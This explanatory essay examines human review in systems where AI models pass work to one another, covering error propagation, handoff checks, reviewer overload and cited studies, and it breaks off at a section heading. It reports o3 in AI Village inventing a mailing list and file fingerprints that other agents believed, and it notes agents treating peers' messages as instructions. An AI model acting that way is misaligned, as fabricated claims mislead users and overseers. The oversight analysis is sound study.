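# Human review in systems where AI models feed one another

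## What human review means when AI models feed one another

Human review of AI means that a person examines what a model has produced or is about to do, and can approve, correct or stop it. In the simplest case, a person asks a model a question and judges its answer. In a multi-model system, the output of at least one model is the input of another, and no person sees what passes between them unless someone arranges for it.

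Suppose a firm wants short reports on listed companies. One model extracts the figures from a company's annual filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A second computes growth rates and ratios from them, a third writes a report of a few hundred words, and a fourth edits the text. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) uses nearly this chain to study how errors travel between models. In that study, the second model works only from what the first has extracted. The paper plants false figures right after the first stage to test how far they get.

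Suppose the filing gives revenue of $504 million, up from $480 million the year before, and an operating profit of $54 million. The first model swaps two digits and extracts revenue of $540 million. The other three models then do exactly what their instructions ask. The second correctly calculates from that figure that revenue grew by 12.5 per cent and that the operating margin was 10 per cent, when the true values are 5 per cent and 10.7 per cent. The third writes that the company is growing fast, and the fourth improves the prose.

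### Agents, handoffs and loops

Whether these models are agents depends on how the firm has set them up. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, defines an agent by its loop of planning a step, acting through its tools and observing the outcome. By this definition, an extractor is an agent if it searches the Commission's database, opens a document, finds that it covers the wrong year and searches again, but not if it receives the text of a filing and returns a table in one pass. Definitions vary, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges that there is no consensus.

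A handoff is the point where one model's output passes to another. The filing chain has three handoffs. A handoff can be free text or a form with fixed fields. Reid and colleagues illustrate the difference with an assistant that books travel. If it receives a plain paragraph that leaves out the departure airport, it assumes the traveller is leaving from head office and buys the wrong ticket. But it stops and asks when it receives a form with an empty airport field. A form would help the filing chain in the same way if the first model left out a currency or a year. It would not catch the false 540, because that number fits the revenue field.

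The filing chain is a pipeline because its handoffs all run in one direction. It becomes a feedback loop if a model's output returns, through other models or a shared store, as that model's later input. This could happen if the writer and the editor sent a draft back and forth. It could also happen less visibly, if the firm kept its finished reports in a folder where the first model looks up last year's figures. Twelve months later, the chain would then use the 540 as the base for the next growth rate. If revenue had in fact risen to $530 million, an increase of 5 per cent, the chain would report a fall of about 2 per cent.

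IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common designs: agents that work one after another, a supervising agent that coordinates specialists, and a "swarm" whose members work at the same time and hand off to each other as needed. Even the supervised design contains a loop if the supervisor reads the specialists' results before assigning more work. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another. The exceptions were mostly coding tools that start several workers in parallel, and customer-service systems in which one agent routes a query to another. Many of these customer-service systems had only one agent active at a time.

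A gate is a point where work waits until it passes a check. A program or a person can do the check. For example, a program that subtracts costs from revenue and compares the result with the stated profit would stop the false 540, if the first model had also extracted the costs. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) treat human checkpoints as software components on the same level as agents and tools. Execution pauses at a checkpoint until a person gives permission, clarification or some other input.

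Escalation sends a case to a person instead of letting it proceed automatically. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a division of labour in which agents make most of the routine decisions and people handle exceptions, high-risk cases and anything that needs contextual judgement. But some rule or model has to recognise the exception. If the firm's chain never extracts the costs, nothing marks the 540 as odd and it isn't sent to a person.

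### Before the act, during the run, afterwards

Writers on oversight usually speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they disagree on what the phrases cover. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* uses both. *Human Agency and Oversight* defines being in the loop as being able to intervene in every decision cycle, which in many cases is "neither possible nor desirable". Its definition of being on the loop includes intervening while the system is still being designed. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) more simply defines the first as direct intervention inside the decision cycle and the second as monitoring with intervention when needed.

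The most useful test, from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), is what happens if the person does nothing. If no output appears, the person is in the loop, a position the paper compares to a gate. If the output appears anyway but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop, and works more like a switch. Someone who must sign a report before it goes out is in the loop, however routine the signing has become. If the report goes out unless they veto it within half an hour, they are on the loop.

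*Approval before the act.* A reviewer placed between the first model and the second can check the extracted table against the filing in a minute and stop the false 540 before another model uses it. A reviewer placed just before publication can still stop the report, but has to trace a sentence about rapid growth back to a ratio, then to a figure, and then to a page of the filing. Both arrangements hold up the chain until the reviewer arrives, which may take a while at night, and neither helps if the reviewer looks at the error and misses it.

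Suppose one employee supervises a run in which the firm processes two hundred filings in an evening. She sees that the first model has failed to open thirty documents, or that a report gives an operating margin of 400 per cent, and she pauses the run. In *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025), supervision differs from escalation because the supervisor intervenes on her own judgement and not at the system's request. But she has to notice something unusual first. An incorrect growth figure of 12.5 per cent looks ordinary, so the report goes out while she is looking at the thirty missing documents.

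*Audit afterwards.* A week later, an auditor compares a sample of the reports with the filings and finds the 540. The firm publishes a correction and its engineers change the first model's instructions, but this doesn't undo share purchases people have already made because of the report. Baum and Laux class such periodic reviews as a delayed form of on-the-loop control, which corrects what the system will do next but not what it has already done. If the firm instead held every report until a weekly check, they would count the check as live supervision with a delay, despite the same wait, because the checker could still act before a report took effect. In the version of the chain with the shared folder, an audit too late for this year's report can still prevent the error in next year's, as long as somebody corrects the stored figure as well as the published one.

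Real systems mix these. IMDA's scale of human involvement ranges from a person who directs and approves every step, through approval at significant steps and then only at critical ones, to an agent that works without approval and whose actions someone may audit later. In Baum and Laux's example, the driver of a self-driving car must confirm each lane change and may override the route, but has no time to intervene in emergency braking. The driver can only adjust the braking's sensitivity in advance. Setting limits beforehand is a form of control, and sometimes the only one available, but it is not review, because nobody examines an output.

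### What lies in front of the reviewer

The moment of review leaves open what the reviewer gets to see. In the filing chain there are at least four candidates.

A handoff is small, and early in the chain it is close to its source. The first model passes on a table of perhaps twenty numbers, and a person can find each one in the filing.

An action is something the system does to the world outside it, such as mailing the report to subscribers. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data. It also recommends keeping approval requests short and clear, without long logs. A request to approve "annual report, 400 recipients" lets the reviewer stop a mailing to the wrong list, but it doesn't show where the report's revenue figure came from.

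Reviewers probably see the final output most often, because it is what the firm wanted. They can judge whether it is clear, whether it answers the question and whether it contradicts something they know, but they lack an outside point of comparison. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) states that effective assessment presupposes judgement that is at least partly independent of the system under scrutiny. A reviewer who checks the finished report against the chain's own table of ratios will find that they agree, but the same chain produced both.

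A reviewer can also read the record of the whole run, which engineers call a trace. It contains the inputs each agent received, its intermediate reasoning, its use of tools, and the messages between agents. Luo and Leon-Garcia argue that the behaviour worth governing includes these intermediate steps as well as the final output. A reviewer needs the trace to see that the 540 entered at the first stage and that everything after it was sound. The trace is also the longest thing to read. Reid and colleagues warn that the reasoning behind a decision may be scattered across several agents' logs, and *ProofAgent Harness* says that full human review becomes expensive, slow and inconsistent when it must cover every transcript and tool call.

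### The argument for more review

The usual argument for human review in these systems has three premises: errors spread from one model to the next, nobody can infer the behaviour of the whole system from the behaviour of its parts, and people catch what models miss. The conclusion is that the more the models interact, the more human review the system needs.

IMDA illustrates how errors spread with a supply chain in which one agent invents an inventory figure and later agents order far too much or too little stock. But the premise matters only if later models pass errors on more often than they repair them, and they may not. If the third model in the filing chain also received the chief executive's letter to shareholders, which mentions "modest growth", it might flag the 12.5 per cent.

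The claim about wholes and parts differs because it needs no initial mistake. Suppose the firm instructs the writer to state every caveat and the editor to keep the text under 400 words. Each passes its own test, but together they may send the same sentence back and forth endlessly, or settle on a report that omits the one caveat investors needed. Reid and colleagues argue that individually safe agents do not necessarily make up a safe system, and they propose testing the assembled system under realistic conditions. Their premise supports examining the whole system, but a further argument is needed to show that a person must do this while the system is in use.

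The claim that people catch what models miss has two parts. Reviewers must detect a useful share of the errors put before them (their catch rate), and those errors must be ones that the automatic checks would have missed. A reviewer who finds forty spelling mistakes that a later model would have corrected can have a high catch rate without improving the final output.

Finally, the word "more" in the conclusion could mean more reviewers, more time on each case, or more points at which the work stops for review. If it means a human check at every handoff, the number of checks depends heavily on how the models are connected. A pipeline of *n* models has *n* − 1 handoffs. If every model can write to every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1) channels. Four models therefore need 3 checks in a pipeline and 12 when fully connected, and ten models need 9 and 90. At five minutes a check, one pass over ten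 models takes a reviewer 45 minutes in the pipeline and seven and a half hours in the fully connected system.

Those hours come out of a review budget, the number of cases or hours of attention that the firm's reviewers can give in a period. European law requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it does not give reviewers more time, and IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. The reviewer is also not always a specialist with time set aside. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that agents commonly ask their own users for approval, so the employee who ordered the report and wants it by noon must also find the fault in it.

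Review can also fail while people are still signing off on requests. Reid and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In what they call saturation, requests arrive faster than people can weigh them, so reviewers come to trust the system or approve by reflex. The other is illegibility, where the reviewer has every log but still cannot work out what the agents did together.

Both problems grow with the number of agents and the traffic between them. The serious objection to the argument is that the interaction that makes review more desirable also makes each hour of review less useful. A firm could accept all three premises and still do better by moving its one reviewer from the finished report to the first handoff than by hiring a second person to read finished reports.

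## How an error passes from one model to the next

A common way to estimate a chain's reliability is to multiply the success rates of its steps. If a task takes ten steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, all ten succeed in 0.95¹⁰ of runs, or about 60 per cent. With twenty steps, the figure falls to about 36 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, and they often don't. A badly scanned filing will be harder to read for both the model that extracts the revenue and the model that reads the footnotes. If all ten steps failed on the same 5 per cent of filings, the chain would succeed on the other 95 per cent. So when the steps share their difficult cases, the chain's success rate is higher than the product of their success rates.

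The calculation also assumes that nothing repairs a model's mistakes. If later steps repaired half of them, each step would in effect be 97.5 per cent reliable, and ten steps in a row would all succeed about 78 per cent of the time. Some mistakes need no repair, because the false figure never reaches the report.

How much repair to expect depends on the kind of work. Reid and colleagues treat software as an exception, because a program can test the output and errors surface quickly. A long-range plan can't be tested against anything, and early errors compound over every later step. The filing chain looks closer to software because the correct revenue is printed in the filing, but only the first model reads the filing.

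### From a figure to a sentence

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar measured what happens to a false figure in such a chain. They took 140 questions about real company filings from FinanceBench, which includes expert answers, and had four models work on each question in turn: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. After the first stage, a program altered 346 numbers, two or three per question, shifting amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

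They then ran two detectors on the output of every stage. The first was GPT-4o, instructed to act as a forensic auditor and flag suspicious claims without seeing the filing. The second was a simple program that compared each number with the expert answer, the supporting passages and the researcher's unaltered output.

| Output of | Form of the error | Model judge | Number matcher | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
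| Researcher | figure | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | ratio or growth rate | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | prose | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | edited prose | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

For both detectors, the largest fall comes at the first handoff. The analyst has turned a number that a checker could compare directly with the filing into a rate, like the 12.5 per cent growth in the earlier example, so the checker must first work out which two figures it was calculated from. After the third stage, the text contains only the claim that the company is growing fast, which could fairly describe growth of 10, 12.5 or 20 per cent, so nobody can recover the original number.

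The writer may also add to the error. In Singh and Pawar's illustration, a false cost figure for Boeing becomes a percentage increase, which the writer attributes to supply-chain disruptions. A reader who checks that explanation may well find that supply chains were disrupted, and become more confident in the number.

At the end of the chain, both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors, or 23.7 per cent. Singh and Pawar infer that the chain itself makes errors invisible, since they say every error was detectable at the first stage. This is slightly too strong, because in their table 97.7 per cent were detectable at that stage, and seven errors were detected only later. A more serious doubt is that the rates appear to be shares of all 346 errors at every stage, so a false figure that the writer left out would count as undetected. Some of the decline may reflect errors dropping out of the text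 rather than becoming harder to detect.

A better judge catches more errors, but not all of them. When Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's output to four other models, detection rates ranged from 51.4 per cent for Llama 3 70B to 87.0 per cent for the much newer Qwen3.5. The models caught 71 to 98 per cent of the false percentages, many of which looked absurd, but only 49 to 86 per cent of the false dollar amounts. A wrong amount is often plausible, and a model that hasn't seen the filing can't tell whether 504 or 540 is correct.

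### Checks at the end and checks at each handoff

Singh and Pawar also rebuilt the chain on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran three versions of it. With no check, 60.7 per cent of the planted figures remained in the final report. With the number-matching program at the end, 58.4 per cent remained. With the same program at each of the three handoffs, 16.2 per cent remained, and the share of reports free of planted errors rose to 68.6 per cent, from 18.6 per cent with no check.

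This is the paper's main result, but it is easy to overinterpret. The final check ran after the last model had finished and could detect an error but not send back a correction, so it could not have lowered the survival rate whatever it found. The 2.3-point difference between the first two versions is probably variation between runs. The checks at the handoffs marked the false value and passed a corrected one to the next model. The experiment therefore compares early checks that could correct the error with a late check that could not. It did not test a late check that could lead to a correction, such as an editor who reads the finished report and can return it to the analyst.

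Singh and Pawar found only one false alarm in 266 interventions by the handoff checks, but in 87 of those interventions the next model dropped the false figure without supplying the right one, which left a gap in the report. Ratings of the final text were lower with the handoff checks (3.93 out of 5) than with the end check (4.44). The rater looked only at internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could outscore an accurate one with a gap.

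Even in the unchecked version, 39.3 per cent of the planted figures disappeared, which complicates the premise that errors spread. Most were lost at the writing stage. The false figures were present in 92.2 per cent of cases after the analyst and in 65.9 per cent after the writer, which had 300 to 500 words and no room for every number. The writer omitted figures more than it corrected them. The measure counts only the planted number itself, so a growth rate that the analyst calculated from it can remain after the number is gone.

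### Why the product comes out too low

Singh and Pawar also give a formula for chains of any length. If *s*ₖ is the probability that an error escapes the check at handoff *k*, the share that survives all the checks is the product of the *s*ₖ. The three checks detected 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 per cent of the planted errors, so the escape probabilities are 0.246, 0.483 and 0.893. Their product is 0.106, so the formula predicts that about 10.6 per cent of errors survive. Singh and Pawar measured 16.2 per cent.

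They attribute the difference to false figures that the program failed to match because a model had rounded them, converted their units or written "71.2B" for "$71.2 billion". That is plausible, but a deeper problem is that the formula again assumes the checks are independent. All three checks together caught 76.9 per cent of the errors, only 1.5 points more than the first check alone. If the checks had been independent, 43 per cent of the errors that got past the first would have got past the other two as well, but about 94 per cent did. The same program, with the same reference figures, tends to miss the same errors each time it runs.

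Dependence between steps made the ten-step chain more reliable than the product of the steps' success rates. Checks that depend on one another, however, let through more errors than independent checks would.

The checks together missed 23.1 per cent of the errors, more than twice the prediction. Only 16.2 per cent survived to the end, presumably because some of the missed errors disappeared without being caught. If they disappeared at the same rate as in the unchecked chain, about 14 per cent would remain, which is not far from the observed figure.

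The third escape probability, 0.893, is a share of all 346 planted errors, but only 24.6 per cent of those were still in the text after a writer had turned it into prose. The figure therefore does not show that nearly nine in ten errors are beyond recovery at that stage, as Singh and Pawar take it to mean. Of the errors present at each point, the three checks caught roughly 78, 74 and 43 per cent. Detection does get harder, but much less steeply than when the catches are counted against all planted errors, which gives 75, 52 and 11 per cent.

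The data also do not show how much the first check would have achieved alone, because Singh and Pawar did not run a version with only that check. The first check flagged 75.4 per cent of the planted figures, but 70.2 per cent were still in the analyst's output. The large drop came one stage later, after the second check had flagged many of the same figures again. Singh and Pawar nevertheless recommend paying for the first check before any other.

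These numbers come from a narrow setting. The errors were numerical and artificial, and all were larger than the slip from 504 to 540, which is about 7 per cent. The chains had no branches or loops and ran on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, small models from 2024 and 2025 that are well behind those of late 2026. The checks were automatic and compared figures against references, so the catch rates are weak evidence of how a human reviewer would perform. A reviewer might spot a figure from the wrong year that a matching program would accept, or might skim the table and spot nothing. The order of difficulty, from figure to ratio to sentence, probably does carry over, because it results from the information that each step discards.

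### When later models can see the question

Later models do repair errors when they have something to check them against. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) ran 673 multiple-choice questions through a chain of three roles. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the problem in light of it, and a critic reviews the result. Unlike the models in the filing chain, the executor and critic both receive the original question.

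Barrak filled the roles with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations. As planner, Gemini was wrong on 7.35 per cent of questions from standardised exams, Claude on 13.43 per cent and GPT-4o on 40.49 per cent. Their error rates on programming questions ranged from 0.79 to 11.02 per cent. Barrak concludes that the vast majority of failures the chain could not recover from began with the planner.

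He gives no percentage for this, and his rule for assigning blame makes the result more likely. When all three models answer wrongly, he blames the planner. He blames the executor only if it changes a right answer to a wrong one and the critic fails to restore the right one. A question that is too hard for all three models therefore counts against whichever model went first. The "plan" is also just a letter from A to E, so the study is weaker evidence about flawed plans for long projects than its vocabulary suggests.

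In Barrak's other results, later models repaired many of the errors passed to them. In the two of the eight combinations that used GPT-4o as planner, 40.49 per cent of answers to the exam questions were wrong at the first stage, and an average of 16.0 per cent were wrong at the end. The later models must therefore have repaired at least 60 per cent of the planner's errors. On a set of logic questions, the same comparison shows that they repaired at least 16 per cent. Every model in either later role corrected wrong answers more often than it made right answers wrong. Claude as executor did best, repairing an error in 10.01 per cent of cases and introducing one in 0.25 per cent.

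He also credits structured handoffs with large gains. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on the programming questions rose from 61.42 to 97.64 per cent when he replaced a simple chain with one that had defined roles and a fixed format. Yet Claude as planner was wrong on only 3.94 per cent of those questions before any handoff. Most of the gain appeared in the first answer, so it must have come mainly from the new instructions or answer format, not from models catching each other's mistakes.

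The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the most obvious explanation for the difference in repair is access to the source. Barrak's critic can work the problem again, while the reviewer in the filing chain can only check whether the report is internally consistent, and a report built consistently on a false figure passes that check.

### How the arrangement of agents matters

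Some systems arrange models in groups rather than in a chain. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group, typically of three working agents, across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. In an independent group, the agents work separately and a final step merges their results. In a centralised group, an orchestrator assigns work and examines the results. In a decentralised group, the agents debate, and a hybrid group has both an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents. The last column of the table below is calculated from the success rates.

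| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a post on Google's research blog, brought the figure of 17.2 to a wide audience. It describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake propagates to the final result, and says that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times. A reader could easily take this to mean that such groups fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

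The single agent failed at 53.4 per cent of tasks, so no group could fail even twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit for *n* agents with independent errors, where one uncorrected error is enough to spoil the whole. If each agent errs with probability *p*, the group fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most *np*. Three agents can therefore fail at most three times as often as one.

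In the current version of their paper, Kim and colleagues call the factor of 17.2 "trace-level". It estimates, from the tokens in the run records, how coordination failures compound during a run, and it is separate from the rate at which the system gets tasks wrong. The factor has no significant effect of its own in their statistical model of success rates. The 17.2 is a real result of their analysis, but it is a poor guide to how many wrong answers will reach a reviewer.

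Their factual error rates are a better guide. Groups that used an orchestrator or a debate made on average 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than a single agent, and 31.4 per cent fewer on financial tasks, where structured numbers are easier to verify. Independent groups made 4.6 per cent more. Centralised groups left out needed context in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for single agents, but numerical drift fell only from between 20.9 and 24.1 per cent to 18.3 per cent. In hybrid groups, drift rose to 26.4 per cent as rounding errors spread. Orchestrators seem to be better at detecting missing context than small numerical errors.

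Even the disadvantage of independent groups may not last. Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on web-research tasks. An independent group of GPT-5.2 agents got 35 per cent of tasks right, compared with 45 per cent for a single agent, but groups of Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash agents did slightly better than a single agent.

None of these arrangements is a straight chain like the one that processes the filings. The closest comparison is a planning task in Minecraft, where each action changes the materials available for the next. All four kinds of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse on it than a single agent. Judging by the records, this seems to be because the groups split a three-step job into artificial subtasks and spent their limited budget on messages about them, rather than because errors snowballed.

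A hub can also spread errors faster. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses mathematics from the study of epidemics. An error grows at first if *βρ* > *δ*, where *β* is the rate at which agents adopt an error from their neighbours and *δ* is the rate at which they drop it. *ρ* is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections, and it increases with the number of links. For four agents that all talk to one another, *ρ* is 3, so an error grows at first if *β* is more than a third of *δ*. In the paper's experiments, errors saturated quickly in hub-based and densely connected systems and built up more slowly in decentralised ones.

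This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that the hub contained errors best, but the two results are compatible if it matters where the error starts. An orchestrator that compares its workers' results can stop one worker's mistake, but its own mistakes go out to all of them at once. If it assigns four specialists the wrong financial year, their reports will agree with one another and give it no reason to check.

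## Why interacting models are hard to predict

The second premise of the argument for more review is that nobody can infer the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of its parts. This is vaguer than the claim that errors spread, because predicting a system could mean saying what it will do on a particular run, or only how often it will do each kind of thing over many runs. We can predict that about half of a thousand coin tosses will be heads, even though we can't predict any single toss. A firm mostly needs to know how often its models will fail rather than when.

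Interacting models are hard to predict for four reasons: random variation in each model, feedback loops, the models' adaptation to one another, and records too large or scattered for a person to read. Testing each model alone reveals the random variation fairly well, but the other three poorly or not at all.

### Random variation

A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from options weighted by probability, so the same input can produce different outputs. An engineer can measure this variation by giving the extractor in the filing chain the same document two hundred times and counting the different answers.

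Connecting models multiplies the possibilities. If each of four models has three typical responses to whatever it receives, a run can take 3⁴ = 81 paths. With ten models it can take 59,049. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier report from Reid's group, likewise notes that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially. But many of these paths lead to the same result. For example, whether the extractor writes "$504 million" or "504,000,000" matters only if a later model misreads one of them.

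The paths that matter are the rare ones that end badly, and finding them takes many runs. If a failure occurs in 1 per cent of runs, a hundred test runs will miss it about 37 per cent of the time, and an engineer needs about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Reid and colleagues warn that the computing needed to test whole systems can become prohibitive. More runs still give a better estimate of the failure rate, as long as the system stays the same from one run to the next.

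### Two sellers and a book about flies

A feedback loop can produce surprising results even if every part behaves predictably. A clear example, which involves no language models, comes from *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011). A researcher in Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

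Eisen watched the two prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Eisen presumed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper. He guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have to buy a copy elsewhere if someone ordered it, so it priced the book well above profnath's and hoped its better customer ratings would still attract a buyer.

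Tested alone, neither program looks dangerous. Given a competitor's price of $50, profnath's would ask $49.92 and bordeebook's $63.53. Connected, they multiply the price in every round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

an increase of about 27 per cent. After *n* rounds, a starting price *p* has become *p* × 1.2684ⁿ. When the laboratory first looked, bordeebook's price must have been about $2.2 million. Ten rounds multiply that by 10.8, which gives the peak of $23,698,655.93 that the book reached on 18 April.

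The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Resetting a price doesn't remove the loop that raised it. The new prices differed by the same factor of 1.27, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running. If profnath's was too, the next round would have raised bordeebook's price to $171.20. Climbing from $134.97 back to the peak would take about 51 rounds, or a little over seven weeks at one round a day. Two agents that completed a round every minute would get there in less than an hour.

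As Eisen points out, neither program had a sanity check. If bordeebook's program had capped its price at $500, a climb starting at $134.97 would have stopped in the sixth round without anyone looking at it.

The case supports the claim that interacting models are hard to predict less than it first seems to. Anyone who knew both factors, and knew that the programs were reacting to each other, could have predicted the whole episode by multiplying the factors. The price rises if the product is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Testing the programs separately would have shown each factor but not the connection. Language models are harder to predict because they don't shorten a text or strengthen a claim by a fixed factor. Their response depends on the wording they receive. An engineer would have to run the connected models for many rounds to see whether their changes grow or die out.

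### When the rules themselves change

The sellers' programs apparently followed the same rules throughout, but agents that keep notes can change how they respond over time. Suppose the writer in the filing chain records how the editor revises its drafts, and the editor often deletes "partly" and "may" to save space. After fifty reports, the writer has noted that it should state growth plainly, and it stops including cautions for the editor to delete. The firm tested these same two models in January, but the writer now works from notes that didn't exist then.

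Reid and colleagues call this kind of change shared-understanding drift. The agents' vocabulary and conventions gradually stop matching the facts or the original task, even though each agent may reason validly from the information it has. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, stable patterns between agents can also break down suddenly, and replacing one model with a newer version can change the behaviour of the whole system.

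*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), which draws on existing studies, finds signs that a small group of agents may set the conventions for many others of the same type. If so, two large populations that differ only in that small group could settle on different conventions, and testing one would be little help in predicting the other.

Even a good test of the assembled system can go out of date. Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that makes reservations and passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents. Six months later, the agent's own code may be unchanged, but dozens of agents from many providers now compete there for scarce slots and have adjusted their strategies.

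### The list that never existed

AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together, mostly without supervision, for two hours a day. Each agent has its own computer and memory, and they share a group chat that visitors can join. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how, in early summer 2025, the agents tried to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

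OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people to publicise the event and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and all four agents then spent four days trying to recover its contents. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox but found only the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline with a machine-written summary that may contain errors, adds that o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there.

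Several people repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but the correction did not last, partly because the false claim had already spread beyond the chat. AI Digest observes that the other agents tended to believe o3's inventions and write them into their memories. By then the list was in the chat, in the agents' separate notes and, as an empty file, on the shared drive. A correction in the chat changed none of the other copies, so an agent that later checked its notes or found the file encountered the claim again. Reid and colleagues say that every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed.

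Searching didn't help either, because an agent that can't find a list can't tell whether it was lost or never existed. The visitors were also unreliable guides. Some gave useful advice about booking a venue, while others suggested looking at cat pictures or asked for emails about budgies. An agent that did whatever they said would have lost time in other ways.

One human instruction did take effect at once: when the organisers told the agents to stop looking for venues and choose a park, o3 chose one immediately. This could be because the message came from the organisers rather than visitors, or because it gave the agents something to do, whereas the visitors' messages denied a stored claim and left the agents still needing guests. We can't tell from a single case which difference explains the result.

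The accounts also differ on how the search ended. Reid and colleagues write that a human stepped in after each agent had spent more than eight hours on it. AI Digest reports only that the agents gave up and recognised that the list had never existed.

A tester working with o3 alone could have discovered that it makes things up. Predicting which inventions would last was harder. During the same project, Gemini 2.5 Pro made good illustrations for the story and emailed one to the other agents. They ignored it, and none of the illustrations reached the finished work. AI Digest was still trying to understand why some information entered the agents' collective memory and some did not.

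These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may check such claims better. But *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a spectator's account of a later season, describes agents that were supposed to start a newsletter and instead spent much of a week fixing software, apparently left over from an earlier project. The account raises the possibility that models trained to follow instructions are too ready to treat other agents' messages as instructions. This is a reasonable explanation, but the account doesn't test it.

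### Too much to read

When prediction fails, people can still try to learn from the record. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages in one incident. At 30 seconds a message, one person would need about 583 hours, or nearly fifteen working weeks, to read them all.

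Reading the messages in order would not be enough to understand them. A reviewer also needs to know what information each recipient already had and what it did next, which may be recorded in different logs. The agents' written reasoning provides some of this information, but Reid and colleagues caution that it can differ from the strategy an agent follows. They recommend software that searches, groups and summarises the logs. This leaves the reviewer with less to read, but dependent on what the software selects.

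Engineers learn what to expect from a system by reading the records of earlier runs, so a system is harder to predict when people cannot read its records. This difficulty comes from the limits of human readers rather than from the models, and even a system with no randomness could produce unreadable records. Tests of single models do not reveal the problem because they leave short records in one place.

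### Harm with no faulty step

Sometimes even a complete record contains no step that went wrong. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators fail to find the step that caused a failure. The record may have gaps, the decisive step may be hard to recognise, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. They call the third case diffuse causation, and hold that an investigator can attribute the harm only to the participating agents together. They say better record-keeping would address the first two, but this seems a slightly odd remedy for the second, where the record is already complete.

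One way to look for a decisive step is to test whether changing a step would prevent the harm. *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a method for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, bases its definition of a decisive step on this test. If several errors contribute and no single correction would prevent the failure, the paper selects the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

Suppose ten agents each follow a different company for the same investor, and each may send her one alert a day. Interest rates change, and all ten write to her within a minute. She ignores the alerts, including one about a company that can no longer pay its debts. Removing any one alert still leaves nine, so if the harm is the number of messages, each removal helps equally and the rule in *DCFA* produces a ten-way tie. Each agent followed its instructions, but the system had no limit on the total number of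 alerts.

It is also hard to single out a culprit in the pricing loop, but for a different reason. A change to either program could have stopped the price from climbing. The price would not have climbed if bordeebook had multiplied profnath's price by 1.0017 or less, or if profnath had undercut bordeebook by at least 21.3 per cent. But nobody would call profnath's failure to undercut by that much an error.

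Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies systems safety to AI and draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson's point that accidents can occur when no component has failed. The remedy is to redesign the system so that the hazardous state can't arise, or to add controls that return the system to normal. Experiments can help show where such controls would matter. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a method that randomises an agent's actions and measures how much the team's result varies. This identifies influential agents but does not trace the full sequence of responses through which they affect the result.

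When causation is diffuse, having a human approve more steps one at a time may achieve nothing. A reviewer who saw the ten alerts separately would have good reason to approve each one. To notice the problem, she would have to see them together or have a program count them.

### Complexity and coupling

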